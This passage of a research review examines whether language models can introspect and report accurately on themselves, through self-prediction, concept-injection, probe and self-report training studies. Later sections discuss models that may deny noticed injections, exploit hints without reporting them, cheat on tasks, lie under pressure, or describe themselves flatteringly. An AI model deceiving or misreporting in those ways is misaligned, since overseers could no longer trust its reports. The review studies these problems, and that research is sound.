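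The models understood the prompts well enough. They judged grammar well above chance both when asked and when measured by probability, and those with at least 70 billion parameters did better when asked. But the two methods often disagreed about which sentence was better, with a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect. Larger models were therefore better at answering questions about grammar, but showed no sign of consulting their own probabilities.

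Song and colleagues' prompts didn't ask the models to report on themselves, which limits the result. A model can correctly and honestly answer "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" using only what it knows about English. The study gives linguists a strong reason not to treat such answers as direct evidence of what a model has learned, but it is weaker evidence that models can't report on themselves when asked. It also used models without further training, whereas Binder and colleagues had to train theirs before the models showed a clear advantage at predicting themselves. The obvious next experiment is to repeat that training with a nearly identical model as the outside predictor. If that model predicted the original as well as the original predicted itself, similarity would explain the 17-point gap.

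### Swapping one model's explanation for another's

Both of those tests are about what a model will say, but Mayne and colleagues applied the same idea to explanations. They calculated Normalized Simulatability Gain, the share of a predictor model's errors that an explanation removes, once with the model's own explanation and once with an explanation from another model that had given the same answer. Neither the other explainer nor the predictor came from the first model's family. The comparison used the top three models in each family.

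| Family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Advantage (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points (1.8 to 3.6) |

The advantage of self-explanations appears in every model family, even when the outsider is the stronger model, so greater capability doesn't make up for it. But the advantage is very small, about 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points of prediction accuracy. Explanations from an outsider that knew only the question and the answer removed 28% to 33% of the predictor's errors, which is 88% to 95% of the reduction achieved by the model's own explanations. Any competent model that agrees with the answer can therefore provide nearly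 all the practical value of these self-explanations.

Even the small remaining advantage may not come from introspection. Most of these models write out reasoning before they answer, which gives them information the outside observer doesn't have. Anyone who read that reasoning would have the same information, so using it doesn't require access to the model's internal activity. Gemma 3, the only family that doesn't write out its reasoning, had the smallest advantage, but it was still clearly above zero. Mayne and colleagues take that as evidence of an introspection effect.

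The similarity objection applies here as well. The researchers excluded explainers from the same family, which kept the outside observer independent but also removed the closest matches. A model from the same family might weigh age and cholesterol in much the same way, and so describe those weights equally well without any access to the model it was describing. The published comparison therefore can't separate the effect of self-knowledge from the effect of similarity between the explainer and the model being explained.

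### Clues in the text

The outside observer can be a simple program instead of a language model. If that program can get the right answer from the text alone, the test doesn't require self-knowledge.

Comsa and Shanahan (2025) reported that a model could correctly name its own sampling temperature after writing a sentence. Song, Lederman, Hu and Mahowald disagreed. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026), they found that a model generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence, whatever the real setting was, and a low one after writing a "factual" sentence. The model was also no more accurate than a different model that inferred the temperature from the same prompt and sentence.

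Temperature is an odd subject for self-report, because it takes effect only after the model has computed its probabilities for the next word. The model's only advantage over another model is that it can better judge whether it had assigned low probabilities to the words in its sentence. If it had used this information, it should have estimated the temperature more accurately than the other model. It did not, so it evidently relied on the style of the sentence, which any observer can see.

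Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found the same weakness in tests that use a model's hidden states directly. In one test, from Ji-An and colleagues (2025), researchers label sentences according to the model's internal activity as it reads them, then show the model some labeled sentences and ask it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues trained probes on the input embeddings, which are the numbers that represent each word before later layers process it. With the same number of examples, these probes matched or beat Llama 3.1 8B's own predictions, so success on the test may not show that a model is reading its own activity.

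Singh and colleagues also tested labels that had no meaning. The original labels came from a probe for whether an action was morally wrong, so a model could succeed by judging the action. When they shuffled the moral labels before training that probe, it picked out an arbitrary pattern in the hidden states that was just as internal but no longer meant anything. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the most common label, and Llama 3.1 70B did no better.

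In a second test, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), the prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, for example by giving evidence that the capital of France is Rome. The model has to rate its internal preference for one answer on a three-level scale. The probes receive only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and no sign that the prompt contained a contradiction.

| | Preference for the true answer | Preference for the false answer |
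|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B itself | 46% | 54% |
| Probe on two names | 50% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B itself | 48% | 42% |
| Probe on two names | 57% | 50% |

The models had 30 examples to learn from, while the probes were trained on up to 450, so the probes may have had an unfair advantage. Even so, their results show that two names carry enough information to do as well as the models did. The models' scores therefore can't be evidence of privileged access, though the probes' results don't rule it out.

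### Controlling hidden activity without changing the words

Aoki and colleagues tried to design a test in which the text reveals nothing about the model's internal state. They adapted it from neurofeedback, where a person watches a circle grow or shrink with their brain activity and learns to enlarge it without knowing what its size measures. Their models had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, a probe read the model's hidden states and turned them into a score from 0 to 100, which the model had to maximize. The score might measure, for instance, how positive the model's internal representation of the sentence was. In one condition a more positive reading raised the score, in another a more negative reading did, and in a third the score was random.

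If a model could adjust its hidden states, the readings should have moved in opposite directions in the first two conditions. In the main sentiment results, they rose in all three conditions. At the final turn, the difference between the first two conditions was statistically significant and in the expected direction in 45 of 120 settings, but all the differences were small. Aoki and colleagues rightly present this as a mostly negative result.

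Qwen3-8B produced 19 of the 45, out of a possible 30, while Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, produced 6. If control of hidden states came with scale, the larger model should have produced more. Over half of the 45 came from the sentiment sentences, where the scores themselves might have caused some of the effect. A run of high scores is good news, and a model that has just read good news may process a neutral sentence more positively. Since the readings were mostly rising, the condition that rewarded positivity would have displayed more high scores. Showing a model the scores from another session would be an easy way to check this.

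Controlling a state is also harder than reporting one. People can say they are nervous long before they learn to calm down, so failure here is only weak evidence about whether these models could have described the state.

### Planting a concept and asking whether the model notices

Researchers can change a model's hidden states without changing its text, so that the text doesn't reveal the answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports using this method, called concept injection, on Anthropic's Claude models.

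To inject "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it was about to respond to "Tell me about dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference is a list of numbers that represents the concept. Lindsey then started a new conversation, explained that the experimenter could inject thoughts into the model, and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added the "dust" numbers to the activations at one layer as the model read the question and replied.

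A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The model also had to report the thought before it mentioned the concept. Without this rule, a model that had started writing about dust could work out from its own words that something was wrong, as any reader could.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network, and the best strength. On 100 trials with no injection, the production models never claimed to detect anything. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that is far below 20%. The 20% figure is slightly inflated because Lindsey chose the layer and strength that worked best.

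Lindsey ruled out several mundane explanations. Injecting a concept didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated yes-or-no questions, so a general bias toward yes doesn't explain its reports. The success rate was still 18% when the prompt also invited the model to name a concept of its choice if it had detected nothing. The model could then have mentioned an injected concept such as dust without claiming to detect it, so a tendency to mention the concept doesn't explain the reports either.

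The ability is fragile, though. Opus 4.1 was best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 replies in 50 suggested that the model had recognized what was happening. The models may well have invented the details they added to successful reports, such as how the thought felt, and the experiment provides no way to check them.

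### Differences between Claude models

The two most capable of the nine production models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, did best. Among the other seven, success didn't correlate strongly with capability. The two Opus models may have done best because they are more capable, or because of something particular to how Anthropic trained them.

Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, made a large difference. The base models often claimed to detect thoughts that weren't there, and none scored above zero once Lindsey subtracted these false alarms from the successes. Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" versions, whose training discourages refusals and puts less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty than that of the production versions. Some of these also gave frequent false alarms. But some of the older models did better in their helpful-only versions than in their production versions,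 which had been reluctant to take part. Both versions start from the same base model, so post-training must have caused the difference.

That is good evidence that developers can change this kind of self-report without building a more capable base model. It is less clear whether they change what the model can detect or only how readily it says yes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious model reports 20% of injections and gives 1% false alarms, while a bold one reports 50% and gives 7%. Lindsey's score, successes minus false alarms, would be 19 points for the first and 43 for the second. Yet both have a d' of about 1.5, so the bold one is merely quicker to say yes. (Lindsey's successes also require the right concept, which this arithmetic leaves out.)

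### Noticing something unusual

Singh and colleagues object that Lindsey's trials were all either normal or injected, so a model that detected only that its state was unusual would pass. They added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", in which the prompt pushes the model toward a concept but nothing is injected into its activations. Four open-weight models often classified these trials as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two.

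This is a fair criticism of the claim that models monitor their own activations in particular, but a weaker objection to the narrower claim that matters for self-report. A model that says "something is unusual" when its hidden states are unusual is reporting accurately on itself, and an outsider who saw only the text of an injected trial couldn't have known that. Outsiders also can't run Anthropic's models with altered activations, so nobody has repeated the gaslight test on Claude, and weaker models might confuse two things that Opus 4.1 can tell apart.

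Singh and colleagues set a higher standard, which they call second-order computation. A thermostat reacts to temperature without representing the fact that it is reacting, and a model might likewise print "I detect a thought" whenever some internal quantity gets too large. They argue that no score on a test of this kind can rule out that possibility, and that researchers would have to find a separate monitoring process inside the model. Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness also requires such a representation, but Lindsey concedes that the experiments give only indirect evidence of one. A report can be accurate without this representation, so whether the report is honest doesn't depend on the model having one.

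### Follow-ups on open models

Work on smaller open models supports some of these doubts. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several follow-ups. Hahami and colleagues found that injections can push models toward saying yes, which makes yes-or-no questions misleading. Lindsey checked Opus 4.1 for this bias, however, and found none. Lederman and Mahowald found that models could notice a disturbance without reliably identifying it. Lindsey's results hint at this too. Random lists of numbers, which stand for no concept, needed a much stronger injection, but Opus 4.1 still reported something on 9 of 100 trials.

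Hahami and colleagues avoided the bias toward yes by asking models where the injection was. Rubin and colleagues used a version of this test on OLMo 3 32B, an open model whose developers published copies saved at many points in training. The model reads nine short numbered sentences, one of which has a vector added to its activations, and picks the number of the altered sentence. Guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time. On the same trials, they also used a probe to try to identify the altered sentence from the model's hidden state at the point where it will answer.

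| Stage of training | Probe finds the sentence | Model names the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

A token is a word or part of a word, and 8.4 billion tokens is very little training for a model of this kind. The information was present almost from the start of training, and the model learned to report it later. Even before training, when the network's weights were random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. So a trace of the injection reaches the end of the prompt because of how these networks are built, and finding it takes no special ability to look inward.

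The early gap isn't evidence about honesty, because the model probably couldn't follow the question at that stage. Its general capability grew throughout training, so it may have learned to report the location simply by learning to answer questions.

The setting was also easy. The researchers injected a vector four times as long as a typical activation right after the first of the model's 64 layers, which must nearly scramble the sentence itself. They chose this setting because the released model answered best with it. When they injected the vector at layer 6 instead, the model's score fell from 89.6% to 37.7%.

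### Whether capability or training decides success

The base version of OLMo identified the altered sentence nearly 90% of the time with no post-training, while Lindsey's base models had no net success. The tasks differ in several ways, most notably in how the models had to respond. OLMo had to choose a number from one to nine, so it couldn't decline and its willingness to claim a detection didn't matter, while Lindsey's models had to volunteer that something was wrong. If a base model can already have the information, post-training probably adds, in part, a sensible threshold for reporting it. This fits a finding by Macar and colleagues, cited by Rubin and colleagues, that yes-or-no detection appeared during preference optimization, a form of post-training that rewards the responses people prefer.

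The evidence that the ability grows with general capability is thin. Opus 4 and 4.1 are the main example, and they come from one developer. On Introspect-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B had the highest score for predicting a word (60.4%), while Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a much newer model, scored 42.6%. In the grammar study, models with up to 405 billion parameters showed no self-access. Some capability is still necessary, because a model has to understand the question and put the answer into words. Beyond that, what a model has practiced seems to matter more than how capable it is, although no study has varied the two independently.

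In one of Lindsey's trials, the injected concept was "ocean", and the model replied that it detected no injected thought, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection had clearly affected the model's reply. Either the model had no usable information that anything was wrong, or it had some and denied it. Lindsey allows for the second possibility and suggests that a habit of refusing could mask what a model notices. Such a denial would be dishonest only in a weak sense, because it would be a reflex.

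None of these experiments gave a model a reason to hide what it had noticed. They measure whether a model can notice an injection and report it when it has no reason to lie. A model that detected every injection and chose to deny it would get the same score as a model that detected nothing. Adding a probe, as Rubin and colleagues did, might show that the information was present in both models, but not that either could use it. To catch a dishonest denial, researchers would need a model that reliably reports injections under these conditions, and would then have to give it a reason to lie, as MASK does for facts about the world. Even the best Claude model in Lindsey's study, with a success rate of 20%, was too unreliable for that test.

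## Training models to report on themselves

Comparisons between models always leave some difference, such as size, training data or developer, that could explain why one reports on itself better. Training experiments avoid most of these differences by measuring the same model's self-reports and task accuracy before and after further training. If only the self-reports improve, the cause can't be scale or greater skill at the task.

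GPT-3 mostly failed to learn to state its rules this way, but later models have done much better. It is less clear whether training gives a model better information about itself or only teaches it what a good answer looks like.

### Learning which answers to trust

Park and colleagues asked models whether they knew the answers to trivia questions, and also trained five small open models to judge this better. A model earned one point for answering correctly and one for correctly saying whether it knew the answer. If only the second point had been given, a model could have earned a perfect score by answering every question wrongly and saying each time that it didn't know.

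The answer and the claim came from separate conversations, so ordinary training methods were awkward to use. Instead, the researchers made many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy on both its answers and its claims, and moved the weights toward the changes that scored best. As before, d' measures how well the claims separate right answers from wrong ones.

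| Model | d' before | d' after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 43% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 36% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 47% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 54% | 56% |

Every model's claims about what it knew improved, but three of the models also became much better at trivia, so part of their gain may come from something that helped with both. Qwen 2.5 1.5B gives the cleanest result because its trivia accuracy fell slightly. It claimed to know 58% of the questions it answered correctly, both before and after training, but the share of wrongly answered questions it claimed to know fell from 50% to 23% (calculated here from the paper's figures). If the model had merely become more cautious, it would also have claimed to know fewer of the questions it answered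 correctly.

After training, this model's d' almost equaled GPT-5.2's 0.94, although GPT-5.2 answered twice as many questions correctly. A short training run can therefore change d' by as much as the difference between a very small model and a leading one. The similar scores don't mean the two models' self-knowledge is equally good, because GPT-5.2's few errors are probably harder to spot.

The gain also carried over to new material. The researchers taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B half of a set of questions and answers about invented events, then gave it the same training on real trivia. Its d' on the invented events was 0.65, compared with 0.20 without the trivia training, while its accuracy stayed at about 51%. Whether the model could answer one of these questions presumably depended mostly on whether it had studied that question, so a general sense of what makes trivia hard would have helped little.

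### Matching explanations to measured influence

In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) trained models to give explanations that draw on the same parts of a question as their answers do. They first estimated how much each word of a multiple-choice question contributed to the model's answer, using LIME, which hides random sets of words and records how the probability of the answer changes. They then estimated how much each word contributed to each of five explanations of that answer. An explanation scored well if the order of the words by importance was nearly the same for the explanation as for the answer.

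The best and worst of the five explanations became a training pair. Direct preference optimization then made the model more likely to write explanations like the better one. The table shows the average rank correlation between answers and explanations for two Llama models.

| Model and questions | Before training | Trained model explains the original model's answers | Trained model answers and explains | Accuracy |
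|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, common sense | 0.182 | 0.202 | 0.206 | 70.3% → 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, easy science | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.149 | 87.7% → 86.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, common sense | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.247 | 67.1% → 66.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, easy science | 0.207 | 0.215 | 0.232 | 81.6% → 81.0% |

The match improved in all four cases and accuracy fell by about a point or less, which is the pattern causal separation predicts. The scores were about the same for right and wrong answers. But the gains were small, and the match was still weak after training.

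The 3B model's explanations of the original model's answers hardly improved. Most of the gain appeared only when the trained model also gave the answers, so training may have changed its answers to fit its explanations better. *Self-CTRL* (2026) treats faithful self-explanation as consistency between what a model says about its behavior and what it does, and a model can become more consistent by changing either one. Some developers would welcome a model that starts doing what it says it does, but this doesn't require better self-knowledge.

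The improvement carried over to other sets of questions, though the results were less clear-cut. After the 8B model trained on one set of commonsense questions, its match on another rose from 0.195 to 0.216, but its accuracy there fell from 81.3% to 77.7%. The drop amounts to ten fewer right answers out of about 278, so it could be partly due to chance.

The choice of LIME is a bigger problem. Admoni and colleagues repeated the work with a second way of measuring a word's influence and found that training on one method brought little improvement on the other. The two methods ranked the same explanation best about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance with five candidates. So the training may have taught the models to score well on one measuring method. Like Parcalabescu and Frank's method, neither checks whether the explanation's statements are true.

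One control helps against the common worry that training teaches a model to imitate plausible explanations. The researchers trained another copy of the 8B model to reproduce the best-scoring explanations, without showing it the bad ones. This made the model's own explanations worse as measured by match, which fell from 0.182 to 0.107, while its accuracy rose by about a point.

### Preferences that common sense can't supply

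A model asked how it chose an apartment can say that it cared about space and quiet, because most people do. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made such guesses useless by giving models random preferences. They invented 100 choosers, such as a Macbeth who is shopping for a condo, and drew five numbers between −100 and 100 for each one. The numbers are weights on features such as ceiling height, and the chooser takes the option with the higher score:

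score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here x₁ is the option's value on the first feature, rescaled to a common range, and w₁ is that feature's weight. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character, without showing them the feature weights behind those choices. They worked out the weights each model was using from its new choices, and these correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it weighed each feature. Finally, they trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half.

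| Correlation between reported weights and weights used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before learning the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The middle row is impressive because the models were trained only on choices, with no examples of reports, and the original models' guesses were almost worthless. The last row shows that training on some reports improves others. This training also helped with characters whose preferences the researchers had never installed, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The result for these characters is less convincing evidence of self-knowledge, because a model choosing a cereal for Jean Valjean has to rely on common sense, which could supply both the choice and the report.

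Plunkett and colleagues appear to have measured these uninstalled preferences only before the report training, so the result doesn't show whether the choices themselves changed during it. They also acknowledge that the models may not be introspecting. Learning to choose like Macbeth may, as a side effect, have made the models tend to state Macbeth's weights.

### The same choices with good and bad reports

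In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on open models, where they could also see what changed inside the network. Qwen3 models of every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters learned to choose well, and by the end the weights they used had a correlation of about 0.9 with the intended ones. But only the 32-billion-parameter model showed signs of learning to report those weights.

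After some adjustment of the training settings, the largest model learned the two skills at very different times:

| Training steps | Quality of choices | Accuracy of reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

No one had trained it to report anything. Atkinson and colleagues then used the two versions to build 32 matched pairs of models, with both models in a pair trained on the same choices of one new character. Every model scored at least 0.9 on its choices. The reports scored below 0.3 for one model in each pair and above 0.9 for the other. The researchers selected pairs for this contrast, so the pairs don't establish how common it is, but they show that models of the same size can have the same skill and very different self-reports.

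The difference seems to depend on where the model stores its preferences. A network processes text in layers, and the model with accurate reports relied on layers five or six earlier than the other one did. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B again but let only its early layers change. The ordinary model reported badly. Versions in which only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers could change reported much better and still made good choices.

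This is some of the best causal evidence available, because the researchers improved self-report without making the model larger or training it to report. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of the network that put preferences into words can use only information from earlier layers. A skill stored in layers after those parts would guide the model's choices but couldn't inform its reports. This resembles the untested explanation that Sherburn and colleagues gave for GPT-3's failure to state its rules.

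The setting is narrow, with five numbers per character and preferences that follow a simple formula. Some results also remain unexplained. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models' reports correlated negatively with their choices, whereas a lack of self-knowledge alone should give a correlation near zero.

### Reports that keep up with new behavior

If a model memorizes facts about itself during training, its reports will go out of date when its behavior changes. Training a model to explain its behavior can cause such a change. Researchers usually base the correct explanations on the model as it was before this training, and it may give different answers by the end.

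Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested for this with Qwen3-8B. They showed it an exam question containing a hint and asked how its answer would change if the hint were removed. The correct explanations came from the original model's behavior, and the researchers never updated them. Training minimized

error in explanations + λ × change in behavior

where λ sets how strongly the second term holds the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones.

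The model's behavior still shifted somewhat, and its explanations shifted with it, which Guo and colleagues call introspective coupling. When the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behavior 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgments about people's stories on Reddit and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. When the researchers set λ to zero, the behavior drifted further and the explanations instead fitted the original model better.

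In another experiment, the researchers taught the model to answer nonsense questions while continuing its explanation training on real ones. It was then right 90.5% of the time about how removing a hint would change its nonsense answers, though it had seen no explanations of them. A copy that had received only the explanation training did no better than chance at explaining the first model's nonsense answers, so memorized explanations can't account for the first model's accuracy.

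The researchers also replaced the correct explanations with ones from Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behavior better than Llama's, though the share that fitted fell from 88% to 69%. This is puzzling because, in a separate test, the effect disappeared when 60% or fewer of the explanations were correct and the rest were randomly wrong. Perhaps another model's mistakes do less harm because they follow a pattern.

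The model may stay up to date by recomputing its answer each time it explains itself. The request for an explanation includes the original question, so the model can compute what it would say without the hint, as Binder and colleagues' models could when they predicted their own answers. When the researchers changed the model's internal activity, its answers and explanations shifted together, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained with λ at zero. This suggests that the answers and explanations share much of the same computation.

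On the exam questions, the model gave the same answers as the original, with and without the hint, in roughly 80% of cases. This figure doesn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the model became better or worse at the exam. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that training can make a model's reports match its behavior than that it can improve honesty without changing skill.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

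In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) built a test with nine kinds of question about a model's own behavior, such as whether an edit to the prompt would change its answer or how often its code would use a certain function. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered a mathematics problem with 623. Both said that a short misleading statement in the prompt wouldn't change their answer, but it changed the answer to 622 in nine of ten attempts for GPT-5.5 and in all ten for Gemini.

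A model whose answers rarely change could score well by always predicting no change, so Zeng and colleagues subtract the score of a dummy predictor based only on how the model usually behaves. On several tasks, the resulting ranking doesn't follow general capability, and some smaller models beat stronger ones at predicting changed answers.

Reinforcement learning on these questions improved the overall scores of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on problems from sources they hadn't trained on. It helped Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Training on one kind of question often helped with others, but unevenly. When the training used long conversations in which the model acts as an agent, two of the models improved on the main test and Qwen3-8B got worse. The headline scores measure only self-prediction, so they don't show whether the models' other abilities changed.

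Two other studies found that training models to report on themselves carries over only a little to cases outside the training. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah (2026) rewarded models for disclosing factors that had changed their answers. Llama 3.1 8B, trained to disclose the influence of random inserted words, also became somewhat better at disclosing the influence of a user's stated opinion. Training on opinions didn't help it disclose the influence of inserted words, and Qwen3-8B showed no transfer in either direction. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports that finetuning a model on a record of its own behavior taught it narrow predictions that didn't transfer broadly. The finetuning also changed the behavior the model was supposed to predict.

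### When a stronger model writes the lessons

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes broader training that started with prompts from real users. The researchers looked for surprising answers, and an AI investigator then edited each prompt and reran the model until it found the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma kept misreading a simple function whose parameters were named "max" and "min", and almost stopped making the error when the investigator renamed them "a" and "b". The models learned to predict whether an edit like this would change their behavior. They also became better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answers, which they had never practiced.

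For the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the investigator was Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus, which the researchers say introduces two confounds. One is distillation, in which a model improves by learning a stronger model's skills. Opus chose which behaviors to study and which edits to try, so Qwen may have learned some of Opus's judgment about language models in general. The other is the capability gap. A strong model can find and explain a weak model's mistakes fairly easily, but a developer studying its best model has no stronger one to use as the investigator.

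As a control, the researchers had a far larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, investigate itself. It learned from edits it had proposed and from reruns of its own behavior. Its predictions also improved, on hints and on new investigations, so the gain doesn't require a stronger teacher. The control does not rule out that the model learned how language models usually react to edits, which would not require knowledge specific to itself.

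A further test supports that explanation. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on Qwen3-8B's behavior, and it predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself; the same was true with the roles reversed. Zeng and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. However, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found one in a hint experiment with Llama and Qwen. The reason for the disagreement is unknown.

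Free explanations improved less than yes-or-no predictions. When the researchers asked models why they had given an answer, without mentioning the hint, only the largest became noticeably better at identifying hints that had mattered. Its score rose from 0.59 to 0.68, while a model that never mentions hints would score near chance. A safety team would mostly want to ask this open question because it often won't know which edit to ask about.

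### Rewarding honesty directly

Most of this training concerns what a model can say about itself when it has little reason to lie. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) aims instead to make models more willing to report honestly. After doing a task, the model writes a separate report, called a confession, which is rewarded only for honesty. If the model cheated on a coding task, for example, admitting it doesn't lower the confession's reward.

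Rewarding a model only for the task gives it no incentive to be open about how it did the task. In Chen, Benton and colleagues' experiment, the models that learned to exploit hints almost never reported doing so. A separate reward for the report could change that without teaching the model to do the task any better.

Training models to confess depends on the grader's ability to detect cheating. If the grader can't detect it, a false denial gets the same reward as a true one, and the model may learn to admit only what the grader would have found anyway. A model may also sincerely deny a fault it hasn't noticed. To show that this training separates honesty from capability, a study would need to find that the model admits more of the faults it was aware of, makes no more false admissions, and performs the same on the tasks.

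MASK is one way to test attempts to make models more honest. Ren and colleagues found that simple interventions, including Zou and colleagues' method of altering a model's internal activity, could reduce lying. But a model can also lie less by evading questions more often, so a lower lie rate is convincing evidence of greater honesty only if honest answers become more common and the model's beliefs stay as accurate as before.

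Ordinary post-training may also improve self-report. Mayne and colleagues followed one model, Olmo 3, through its training, and their results suggest that during post-training its explanations became more useful for predicting its behavior. But post-training teaches a model many things at once, including how to follow instructions, and any of them could have contributed to the improvement.

### Access, wording or willingness

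Atkinson and colleagues come closest to isolating access to information. Their models report five numbers in a fixed format, so skill with words hardly matters, and nothing in the setting rewards a false report. The reports improved without any training on reports, and improved again when the model was forced to store its preferences earlier. Better access explains both results more easily than better wording or greater willingness to report honestly.

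Even there, a model's access to its preferences depends on whether it can reason before answering. When the 32-billion-parameter model could reason first, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training and did not show the early collapse. It may have imagined a few choices and inferred its preference weights from them. So the model at 1,000 steps had some way to find out what it preferred, but couldn't use it when it had to answer at once.

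The report training by Plunkett and colleagues is harder to interpret because it may have improved the models' access to their preferences, but it may also have taught them how to use a scale from −100 to 100, much as a better rating scale improves confidence reports without improving self-knowledge. Training on reports with shuffled numbers would help distinguish these effects, because it would teach the format but nothing about the preferences.

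Park and colleagues can rule out a change in willingness to say yes as the whole explanation, since their smallest model made many fewer false claims after training but almost as many true ones. They can't tell whether training gave the model new information about what it knew or connected its answers to information it already had. Applying only the largest 10% of the weight changes raised d' from 0.20 to 0.75, which was most of the gain. This might suggest that training mostly connected answers to existing information, but a small change to the weights could also create new information.

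Willingness is the least studied of the three, although models seem to slant their reports. Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would do things such as lie under pressure or misuse a tool, and asked the same about capable AI agents in general. Answers to the general question predicted a model's behavior just as well as its answers about itself, but the answers about itself were more flattering and understated harmful behavior. A model that gives a more accurate figure when the question isn't about itself has the relevant general knowledge and the words to express it. It may still sincerely believe that it behaves better than other models, as many people believe about themselves, and the training experiments so far cannot distinguish that belief from a lie.
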